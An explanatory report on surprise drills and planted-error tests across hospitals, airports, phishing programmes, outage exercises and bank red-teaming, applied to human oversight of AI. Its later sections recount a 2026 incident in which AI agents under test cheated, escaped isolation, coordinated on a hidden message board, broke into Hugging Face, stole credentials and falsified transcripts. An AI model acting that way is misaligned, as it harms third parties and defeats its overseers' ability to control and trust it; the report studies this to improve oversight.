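The most worrying result in the Quebec study is that more patients left the emergency department before anyone had seen them after unannounced drills than after announced ones. An average of 8.4 left in the six hours after an unannounced drill, compared with 4.4 after an announced one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). Truchot and colleagues suggest that this may be a reason to prefer announced drills, though they add that the pandemic could explain it.

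Much of the difference existed before the drills began. In the six hours beforehand, an average of 3.8 patients left unseen on days with unannounced drills, compared with 0.8 on days with announced ones. The number rose by 4.6 around the unannounced drills and by 3.6 around the announced ones. Five drills are too few to tell whether that difference of one patient per drill was due to chance.

Time of day is a likely reason for the gap at the start. The six hours before an early-morning drill fall mostly at night, when few patients arrive, and the department had taken in only 18 new patients on average. It had taken in 45 before the unannounced drills, so a queue had probably already formed. Truchot and colleagues report no adjustment for time of day or patient numbers in this comparison. Only two patients left unseen after the one announced drill held in the afternoon, fewer than after any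 of the unannounced drills, but a single drill is very weak evidence.

A simple before-and-after comparison of waiting times can be misleading here. In the area for patients who could walk, the wait rose from 1.6 hours before the announced drills to 2.7 hours afterwards, and there was no such rise around the unannounced ones. The rise probably happened because the day's patients started to arrive at about the time the announced drills ended, not because the drills slowed the department down, since the people taking part had not started work yet.

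So the study does not show that surprise drove patients away or that unannounced drills are safe. Truchot and colleagues conclude that both announced and unannounced drills are safe, but five drills are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the researchers could not follow up the patients who left.

### Do staff learn less from a surprise?

The Quebec researchers interviewed 13 staff, who generally preferred announced drills. Several felt they learned more when they had prepared and did not have to hurry back to patients after the debrief. One nurse complained that people taken off the ward for a surprise drill hardly listened. The interviewees may well be right about the debriefs, but volunteers who came in before work were likely to be more attentive anyway than tired colleagues mid-shift.

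Freund, Andersen and colleagues (2019) dealt with some of these problems in the design of *Unannounced vs announced in situ simulation of emergency teams*. They planned one announced and one unannounced drill on each of eight days, with teams drawn from the staff on call, and completed 11 of the 16. Of the participants, 57% rated their learning as good or very good after an unannounced drill and 66% after an announced one, a difference that could easily be chance. Unexpectedly, more participants found the announced drills stressful or unpleasant (24%, compared with 4% for the unannounced ones), but this difference was not statistically significant either.

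The announced and unannounced drills may have been more alike than they sound. Truchot and colleagues object that anyone who knew the study design could predict the afternoon's drill from the morning's. The announced teams also had only an hour's notice, according to *GENESISS 2*, a review of research on in situ simulation. That left them time to worry but little time to prepare, which might explain why the announced drills seemed more stressful.

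In *Unannounced in situ simulation of obstetric emergencies* (2014), Sørensen, Lottrup and colleagues report that a third of staff found surprise drills in their workplace stressful and unpleasant, midwives more often than others. The debriefs still gave the department information it needed to make changes.

Freund and colleagues set out to measure learning and stress, so their results do not show whether surprise exposes more latent failures. Sørensen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 review that they knew of no study comparing announced and unannounced drills. They still conclude that unannounced drills appear to teach the organisation more, citing the Copenhagen trial, which used only announced sessions, and a follow-up interview study. Their conclusion may be correct, but in 2017 it was an informed guess, and the five unannounced drills in Quebec have added little support for it.

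### What staff can do and what they will do

The main argument for surprise is that an unannounced drill measures readiness, meaning what staff will do on an ordinary day, while an announced drill measures capacity, meaning what they can do when they are prepared. If this is right, both kinds of drill could be worth running, for different reasons, even if they find the same number of threats.

Announcing a drill gives people time to prepare, which can hide problems. In Quebec, the organisers of the announced drills recruited each team of seven in advance, so the drills could not show whether a respiratory therapist would have been available in a real emergency. According to *GENESISS 2*, both kinds of drill can detect latent threats, but unannounced ones are better suited to measuring how fast people respond and whether somebody takes the lead.

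The organisers cancelled two of the Quebec drills for lack of nurses, and a department that cannot spare one or two nurses for half an hour may struggle when two badly injured patients arrive together. In a real emergency it would presumably pull nurses away from other patients, so a cancelled drill does not prove that the department would fail. But the shortage is the kind of condition Reason meant by latent failures, and it is not among the five threats because those two drills never took place.

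The best evidence about readiness comes from New York City. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 unannounced drills in 49 emergency departments between December 2015 and May 2016. In each drill, an actor complained of a recent fever. Some actors had a painted-on rash and reported travel to Europe, which suggested measles. Others had a cough or similar symptoms and reported travel to the Middle East, which suggested MERS, a dangerous respiratory infection. At most two employees of each hospital knew about the drill, and one of them accompanied an evaluator who watched from inside the department. The hospital passed if staff gave the actor a mask and put them in an isolation room.

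Hospitals passed 78% of the drills, but 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least one. Half of the patients who received a mask had it within a minute and a half, while one waited 47 minutes. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 71 of the 81 drills where they asked about recent travel, but in only three of the 14 where they did not. The actors described their symptoms and travel only when prompted, so staff who skipped the question probably never heard the most important clue. Some of the difference may have other causes. A nurse with a full waiting room might forget both the question and the mask, and Foote and colleagues did not record how busy or well staffed the departments were.

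Only 36% of staff cleaned their hands. The rest very probably knew how and had soap available, so they seem to have been able to do it but didn't. An announced drill would almost certainly have produced a higher figure, but Foote and colleagues ran none for comparison, so the size of the gap between capacity and readiness is unknown. Some of the other failures seem to have had more to do with capacity. Several drill reports noted that staff were unsure whether travel to Europe counted as a risk, and they would probably have been just as unsure with a week's notice.

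The New York drills also had an advantage over most hospital drills, because the actor could pass for a real patient until the end. A drill with a mannequin can show how staff answer an unexpected call and how long they take to arrive, but once they reach the bed they know that nobody's life is at stake. One senior nurse in Quebec said that some colleagues left when they saw the mannequin, as a protest against their workload. They would presumably have stayed with a real patient, so in their case the surprise drill underestimated what they would do in a real emergency.

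Drills also don't fully represent an ordinary day, because organisers avoid the busiest times. Truchot and colleagues deliberately chose quieter moments. In Cincinnati, organisers would have cancelled a drill in the early months if the department had 35 or 40 patients, but by the last quarter of the year they could run one with 70. Until an organisation can run drills at busy times, its results will probably look better than they should.

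Surprise may be most useful where emergencies are rare. In *Unannounced in situ simulations*, Walker, Sevdalis and colleagues (2012) describe running unannounced cardiac arrest drills in different parts of a hospital. They found the drills particularly useful for people who seldom see a cardiac arrest, such as radiology staff. They also found problems that could have harmed or killed a patient in a real cardiac arrest. The paper describes their own experience and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that announced drills would have missed the same problems. But a department that almost never faces an emergency has few other ways to find out how it would respond, and many people who oversee AI systems are in a similar position.

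An organisation can learn more by running the same scenario both with and without warning. A team that fails an unannounced drill may have been unable to do the task, or it may have been distracted, short-staffed or out of the habit. If it then succeeds with a warning, more training in the task is unlikely to help much, and the organisers should look at workload, staffing and routine. If it fails again, the problem is more likely to be skill, equipment or the procedure. The team will have had some practice by the second attempt, so the organisers would do better to use different teams or vary the details.

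The same reasoning should apply to someone who checks an AI system's outputs, though only argument supports this so far. If an overseer catches a planted mistake when warned that there will be one, but misses a similar mistake on a normal afternoon, they evidently know how to do the job. The organisation should then ask how many outputs it expects them to check in an hour, and how often those outputs are wrong.

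## What have surprise tests in other industries shown?

Surprise tests in other industries have been good at showing how an organisation performs on an ordinary day, but much less good at improving the performance of the people tested. Airports, large employers, software companies and banks run these tests during live work. None of the tests described here involved overseeing an AI system, so the comparisons with AI oversight are analogies.

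### Planted threats in airport X-rays

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags for hours and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. This practice is probably the closest existing one to planting mistakes among an AI system's outputs.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how threat image projection works. The software takes a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library, inserts it into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and adjusts the colour and brightness to fit the objects around it. The screener judges the bag like any other. The software records the answer and gives the screener feedback, which they would otherwise rarely get. Screeners know that the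 system exists, but not which images will contain a planted threat.

An airport screener's hit rate is the share of planted threats they catch. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to the machine. The average hit rate was 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, and earlier studies reported about 80% to 90%.

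These rates may overstate how well screeners detect threats, because some planted threats look fake. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from the airport's own machines. About a third of the images had at least one obvious flaw. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a scene that no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images where the software put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it put the threat in a bag. A screener might catch a fake because the picture looks wrong, or even learn to look for editing faults instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

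Airports plant fake threats partly because people are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with artificial baggage images in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Untrained people can miss at least 40% of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. One explanation is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and start giving that answer too quickly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the problem persists in trained professionals, including radiologists and American airport screeners.

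Planting threats makes targets more common, so it may improve detection as well as measure it. The laboratory evidence for an improvement is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which researchers tried seven remedies for missed targets, including pairing people up and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only giving people occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped them find more of the rare targets, and it also led them to raise more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting known targets did no better than having two people check each image.

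An airport that plants threats all year tests its screeners under their normal working conditions, because real threats pass through the same machines as planted ones. But an organisation that planted mistakes for only one week would test its staff when mistakes were unusually common, so it would probably overestimate how many they catch the rest of the year.

Baggage screening most resembles the job of an AI overseer who reviews a long series of outputs, nearly all of them correct, such as a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reports on head scans. If the analogy holds, such an overseer will miss a larger share of errors as the tool gets better, simply because errors become rarer.

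### Undercover tests at airport checkpoints

Threat image projection tests the person at the screen, but stopping a real bomb also depends on the body scanner, the search procedures and the other officers. To test all of these together, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, sends testers through checkpoints with hidden guns or fake bombs.

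GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit for Congress, describes how the agency's inspection office runs these tests. Specialists at headquarters build the imitation bomb, hide it the same way in every test, and give each tester a cover story about their trip. The team tells the airport's security director only just before the test starts. Testers go through several checkpoints at the same time and leave after one round, because once the officers at one checkpoint know about a test, nobody can reliably stop the news from reaching the others. Testers, officers and supervisors then discuss what happened. By law, an officer who fails cannot do that task again until they complete remedial training.

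The government classifies most of the results, but some have leaked, and they show screeners missing most of the test items. Police Magazine (2007) reported that screeners missed bomb materials in 75% of 70 tests in Los Angeles and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. According to Good Morning America, ABC News reported in 2015 that investigators had got weapons or explosives through 95% of the time. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cited an unnamed source who estimated that the failure rate in the next round, in 2017, was around 80%. German police run similar unannounced tests, and Krüger and Suchan (2015), in *Humans Are Still the Critical Factor in Aviation Security*, called recent results there alarming.

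These figures don't show how often a real attacker would succeed. According to TSA's *Covert Testing*, its testers are experts with extensive inside knowledge, and most attackers would know much less. The figures are also old, and Jeffrey Price, an aviation security specialist quoted in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), warns against judging today's screening by past audits and wants more recent tests. The undercover results don't contradict the 88% hit rate for planted images, which came from a European airport and measured only whether a screener recognised a weapon on the screen.

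The undercover tests found faults that planted images would miss. After tests at eight airports, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security blamed the technology and the agency's procedures as well as human error (The Washington Times, 2015).

GAO's audit also contains some of the best evidence on whether surprise matters. GAO compared the results of about 12,000 tests from the 2017 financial year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018, in which local airport staff and teams from headquarters ran the same scenarios. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint officers caught a larger share of the threats in the local tests than in the headquarters tests. The exact size of the gap is secret, but it exceeded the agency's own limit for reliable results.

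Officers passed every local test that the auditors watched but failed many of the headquarters tests. The auditors found some likely reasons for this gap. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, an officer said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

Lost secrecy may not explain the whole gap, because local teams had to buy some of the materials for their imitation bombs, which may have made the bombs easier to spot. Still, the comparison uses far more data than the five unannounced drills in Quebec, and it suggests that staff look better than they are when they can tell they are being tested. It does not show whether surprise tests expose more kinds of latent failure.

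The same audit shows how a testing programme can overlook latent failures. After each failed test, local and headquarters testers had to choose one of three causes, all of them failings of the officer: not knowing what to do, doing it badly, or not treating it as important enough. The headquarters testers whom GAO watched usually chose the same cause, and said they did so by default after ruling out the other two. An agency could run thousands of tests this way without recording that a procedure was confusing or a scanner was in the wrong place. However, these tests were only meant to check whether officers followed procedure, and the inspection office examined equipment and procedures separately.

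When the inspection office did identify wider weaknesses, the agency was slow to deal with them. The office had submitted nine weaknesses for repair since 2015, and by September 2018 the agency had not formally resolved any. More recently, the department restricted an important finding from undercover tests to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*.

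An equivalent test of AI oversight would introduce a realistic bad output at the start of the process and see whether it got past the automatic filters, the overseer and the overseer's supervisor. People from outside the team should run the test and vary it enough that nobody learns to recognise it.

### Simulated phishing

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Many employers test their own staff by sending them fake phishing emails and recording who falls for them. Staff generally know that these tests happen, but not when. Anyone who falls for one usually lands on a web page that explains the mistake and gives advice, a practice known as embedded training.

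Two large randomised trials have tested embedded training by giving it to some staff after a mistake and not to a control group. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California.

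| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the trial | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Period | 15 months, 2019 to 2020 | Eight monthly rounds in 2023 |
| Fake emails per person | 8 | 8 |
| Staff who clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |
| Staff who went further, for example by entering a password | 25% | Not measured |
| Result of embedded training | 16% more clicks and 27% more dangerous actions than the control group | Failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group |

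Embedded training therefore made employees slightly less likely to fall for phishing emails in San Diego, but more likely to in the company that Lain and colleagues studied. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up by the same Zurich group, found that training could cause misunderstandings and overconfidence. Ho and colleagues report that the follow-up also found a small improvement from training, but that emails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well. The benefit may have come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists.

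A simple reason for the weak effect is that people did not read the training page. In San Diego, more than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. People who completed an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail later than those who started one and didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think the exercise probably taught them something, because people who completed a plain page of advice did no better than those who left it early. That is reasonable, but the interactive exercise took more effort to finish, so the people who finished it may already have been more careful.

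It is harder to explain why training did harm. In a questionnaire, 43% of the employees who remembered the training page said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. They may have relaxed because they thought somebody else was dealing with the danger. But this is only a plausible guess, because just 151 of the 1,000 employees approached completed the questionnaire.

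The San Diego trial also shows how an organisation can misread its own failure rate. A fake message about Outlook passwords got 1.8% of recipients to click, compared with 30.8% for one about holiday policy. An employer that sent the password email in January and the holiday email in June would see failures rise 17-fold even if its staff had not changed. Similarly, a team that catches obvious planted AI errors one month and misses subtle ones the next has not necessarily got worse. To track its failure rate, an organisation needs to give comparable groups the same errors, or at least use errors of similar difficulty each time.

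More encouragingly, Lain and colleagues found that when some of the fake emails had a short warning at the top, people who saw it clicked 64% less often than those who saw no warning. A more detailed warning was not significantly better. The company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so staff had no chance to get used to false alarms on genuine messages that looked suspicious. The effect may therefore be smaller in normal use.

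The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 people in a company of 1,000 received the same phishing email, at least one would very probably report it within five minutes. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and they reported more when they heard that an earlier report had been correct. The company could handle the volume because software checked the reports first, which left its IT staff to decide on only about one and a half a day, not counting reports of the fake emails.

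The click resembles an overseer approving a harmful request from an AI system because it looks routine. Pressing the report button resembles escalation, and it is a good model for measuring escalation because the company could see how many people raised a concern, how soon, and what happened to the report. But email reporting works well partly because many people receive the same message, so one alert person can make up for dozens who miss it. That backup is missing if only one overseer sees each AI output.

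### Deliberate outages

Software companies sometimes cause failures in their own running systems to find out whether those systems cope as expected, a practice called chaos engineering. O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* describes a related programme that Google's engineers started in 2006. DiRT stands for disaster recovery testing, and the programme covers business processes as well as technology.

*Weathering the Unexpected*, an account from inside Google published in Communications of the ACM, describes the company's main annual exercise. Individual teams write tests for their own services, while a central technical team designs the large ones. Specialists from several areas review every test, which must include a plan for undoing the damage. Over several days, the organisers shut down data centres, network links or offices, often without notice, and keep some leaders and experts from helping. A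 command centre monitors all the tests and reverses any that go wrong. Teams then fix what failed. The exercises have caused accidental outages and some lost revenue.

Many of the failures had little to do with software. In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake that cut off its headquarters in California. A system for approving internal business decisions switched to another site as planned, but it was useless because all the important approvers were at headquarters. They were also the only people who could appoint other approvers. Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency duty, but redirecting alerts to them required a system that the outage had disabled.

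Google's emergency communications plan failed in a different way each time. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google discovered that the line could take only 40 callers. On another call, someone put the line on hold. Everybody had to listen to the hold music, and the organisers had no way to remove the caller.

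Google also simulated a long power cut at a data centre. Staff had to buy a large amount of diesel for the generators without the usual approvers. The company had a written procedure for emergency spending, but staff didn't know where to find it, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

Google is describing its own programme, and it does not say how many tests found nothing or how much the repairs reduced later outages. We therefore can't tell from these stories how often such drills find problems with people and permissions. The stories do show that such problems can exist in a technically strong company with a written plan, and that trying the plan can expose them. A tabletop exercise might well have missed the 40-caller limit.

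Google also has a sensible rule for tests that are too risky to run. A team that already knows its service would fail can skip the test, but Google counts the service as having failed. Under a similar rule, the two Quebec drills cancelled for lack of nurses might have counted as failures.

Of the practices in this section, deliberate outages seem closest to escalation and incident response in AI oversight. A faulty AI tool could likewise keep running because the only people allowed to suspend it are away and no one can stand in for them. A company that uses its own AI system to sort alerts or write fixes could run into the same kind of problem as Google did with its alerts, because stopping the system would also remove the tools staff need to respond.

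### Staged attacks on banks

The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for surprise tests of financial firms, in 2018 and updated it in 2025. Under the framework, hired attackers use intelligence about real threats to attack the live systems that a firm depends on (ECB, 2025). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires the most important banks to undergo a test of this kind at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

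The rules divide the work among several groups. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and how. A "red team" of testers then imitates such an attack. The bank's own staff are the "blue team", who have to notice the attack and respond to it. Qualysec, a company that sells security testing, says they do not know a test is happening. Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows, and it manages the test. The financial authority oversees the work with its own team, an arrangement that European Union (2025), the detailed regulation on these tests, adopts from TIBER-EU.

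The active part of the test lasts at least 12 weeks, far longer than a hospital drill. This gives the red team time to move slowly and hide, so the test can show whether anyone notices a problem that builds up over weeks. Afterwards, the red and blue teams write reports and review the attack together, much like a hospital debrief. They learn which alarms should have gone off and which of the red team's steps somebody saw but ignored.

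These rules are a useful model for a careful test, but they are not evidence that such tests prevent harm. Banks have good reason to keep the results secret, because a published list of weaknesses would help real attackers. The legal requirement shows that regulators consider the tests worth the risk and expense, but that is weaker support than the failure rates published in the phishing trials.

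The closest AI equivalent is a test of whether staff notice an AI system slowly misusing its access to company systems. A planted error in a single output would not test this, because the overseer would have to connect several small signs over days or weeks. The control team is also worth copying. Somebody has to be able to tell a real emergency from the test, but the fewer people who know about the test, the less likely the staff being tested are to get a hint.

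### Measuring an organisation and training individuals

The evidence for using surprise tests to measure how well an organisation would cope is much stronger than the evidence for using them to train the people who fail. In the two phishing trials, which together covered more than 34,000 people, embedded training had a small benefit at best. The same fake emails showed employers how many staff would eventually click, which messages were most dangerous and how quickly somebody would raise the alarm. Lain and colleagues also used them to find that a one-line warning works far better than a lesson after the mistake.

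Surprise tests are also a poor way to choose whom to train. In San Diego, fewer than 10% of staff clicked on a fake email in the first month, but 56% had done so at least once by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven of the emails and then fell for the last one. Training only those who fail one test leaves out many people who will fail the next. If most of the staff can make a mistake, the organisation should probably look for a safeguard that works even when someone makes it.

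Drills can still teach people something. Staff in the Copenhagen trial scored higher on a knowledge test after their simulations, and a hospital drill followed by a half-hour debrief has little in common with a web page that people close after a few seconds. Airport screeners also get much more practice and feedback from planted threats than office workers get from eight emails. The phishing trials mainly show that testing staff and showing them the right answer does not guarantee that they have learned anything.

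Using one test for both purposes can distort the measurement. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results would not affect their jobs, whereas an American airport officer who fails a test must stop doing that task until they have retrained. Retraining may be justified when the task is finding bombs, but it gives colleagues a reason to warn one another. Managers who want good results also have a reason to reveal a test in advance. From 2018, TSA judged its airport security directors partly on how close their local test results were to those of the headquarters teams, which rewards them for an accurate detection rate instead of a high one. An AI company that reported its overseers' catch rates to senior management could add the same safeguard by having outsiders repeat some of the tests and comparing the results.

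## How does human oversight of AI fail in practice?

Human oversight of AI sometimes fails because nobody notices that the system has gone wrong. Experiments in which people receive wrong AI advice show how easily this happens. Oversight can also fail when people notice a problem but don't stop it. In the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs three times over nearly eight weeks before the alarm that led them to stop the AI agents responsible.

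### When the AI's advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT or ignore it. The researchers gave one group suggestions without errors and planted serious clinical errors in the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

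The newsletter AI-Rx reports that three of the six cases contained planted errors. Doctors who received the errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often. The newsletter puts the main effect at 14 points, but the two averages differ by only 11.6, so the larger figure may include a statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 23 points.

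Some of that gap may not be automation bias. AI-Rx attributes the lower scores to exposure to AI, but both groups had AI. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, and right advice probably helped some doctors reach a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed. In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) planned to treat a wider gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. A third group of doctors working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from wrong advice and how much from the lack of right advice.

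The result is still worrying for a hospital, because the tool's mistakes ended up in the diagnosis even though the doctors were free to reject them. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it did not solve the problem.

EDPS describes a similar result from 2023, when 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system suggesting how suspicious each one looked. Accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, for experienced radiologists as well as beginners. EDPS suggests training radiologists in the tool's limits and showing them its confidence level. The Pakistani trial gives some reason to doubt that training alone will be enough.

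### What the experiments leave out

These experiments test one person's judgement of one output at a time. The Pakistani doctors had fictitious patients, with no full waiting room or colleague asking them to hurry. Half of the cases in one group contained a planted error, presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate in a tool it used every day. Doctors may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as happens in baggage screening, but they might also take more care with a real patient. A hospital can therefore conclude from the trial that its doctors can be misled, but cannot use it to estimate how often this will happen.

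The doctors could also disagree with ChatGPT without consequences for themselves. EDPS argues that many overseers find it harder to disagree, because they may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it on specialised data. Many systems also have no way to detect cases they can't handle, although organisations tend to assume that the systems will hand such cases over to a person. The overseer then has to notice the problem without a prompt.

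These experiments don't test what happens after the overseer notices an error. A doctor who spotted a planted error could reject it and go on to the next case. Nobody had to report the fault, find out who was on call at night or switch the tool off for other patients, so evidence about those steps has to come from real events.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well the agents could exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat.

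METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied what the agents did, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside its remit. Most of what is known about the response therefore comes from the technical report by OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in how its conduct looked. Hugging Face's account is a partial check.

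| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June (Saturday) | A security alert led responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July (Sunday) | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal software store | They took the store offline, repaired it and let security tests resume on 7 July |
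| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July (Sunday) | A security alert went off at 12:03 UTC | Responders began to stop the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face and realised that the agents were probably the attackers |

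### Who knew, and who was told?

By the end of June, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI does not explain whether the people who saw it kept quiet or told colleagues who took it no further. A clearer rule about what to report would help if teams did not realise they should report the board, but if colleagues failed to pass reports on, OpenAI would need a better reporting process.

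The gap may have affected the repair on 5 and 6 July. Responders treated the problem as a compromised software store. They removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable routes and told the supplier about the flaw. These steps were sensible, but the agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, and had a new message board later that day. Leaders might have kept the tests closed for longer if they had known that the agents had been cooperating for weeks.

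*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the incident to say that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper's reporters had seen the messages. If this account is right, better contact lists would not have helped, because the employees knew whom to tell and told them, and the executives put the release schedule first.

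### Who could stop the agents, and what delayed them?

The on-call staff on 27 June came closest to stopping the test early. They knew that the test was causing the suspicious activity and that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised letting it continue. That looks bad now, but ExploitGym was a hacking test, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that it was working. Any organisation that tests dangerous abilities will have this difficulty, because its normal work resembles an emergency.

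OpenAI does not say who had the final authority to stop a test. It now plans to clarify who can decide to pause or end such activity, which suggests that this was not clear enough at the time.

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test. In that time, agents read hundreds of stored keys and credentials and took control of more of OpenAI's internal systems. The published timeline doesn't show how much of the delay responders spent understanding the alert and how much they spent finding a way to act on it. But OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt tests across the whole company, so responders probably had no quick way to do that in July.

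Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of experimental models was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Staff can believe they have carried out a stop order in full while a version of the system is still available.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends. OpenAI does not mention weekend staffing as a cause, and three dates are too few to show that it was one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a slightly stronger hint, describing how the intruder spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

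OpenAI believes that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the June alert also reached the people on call, who decided to let the test continue. Another of OpenAI's changes addresses that kind of decision more directly by requiring staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

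### What the victim's side adds

Hugging Face's security team ended the attack on its systems by cutting the agents' network access, and the agents' last action came on the afternoon of 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. But Hugging Face could not switch the agents off because it did not know whose they were, and OpenAI, which could have done so, did not know that they had attacked anyone.

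OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations largely by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. The companies had been in touch about the same attack three days earlier, but neither realised then that OpenAI's agents were behind it. A developer may therefore have to escalate to outsiders as well as to its own managers.

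Hugging Face also had trouble detecting and reconstructing the attack. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one, so staff had to connect many weak signals from several systems. An AI model that sorts security alerts helped them notice the intrusion. But when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. Staff discovered only during the emergency that they needed a fallback, and switched to an open-weight model, which they could download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and check such a model in advance.

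The records were a problem at OpenAI too. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed changed the logs that finally reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Even when an organisation keeps nearly all its records, there may be too many to review in time. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

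These incidents extend beyond one company and one month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models hacked real systems during testing. In a separate incident in May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language website for programmers and used it to share ways of cheating. Outside researchers uncovered the edits in late August. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that by early September OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks without making it public.

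### Overseers without power

Failures of authority are easier to see in organisations that use automated systems to make decisions about the public. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise the grades of school leavers and younger pupils, based partly on their schools' past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged with the society only to a limited extent.

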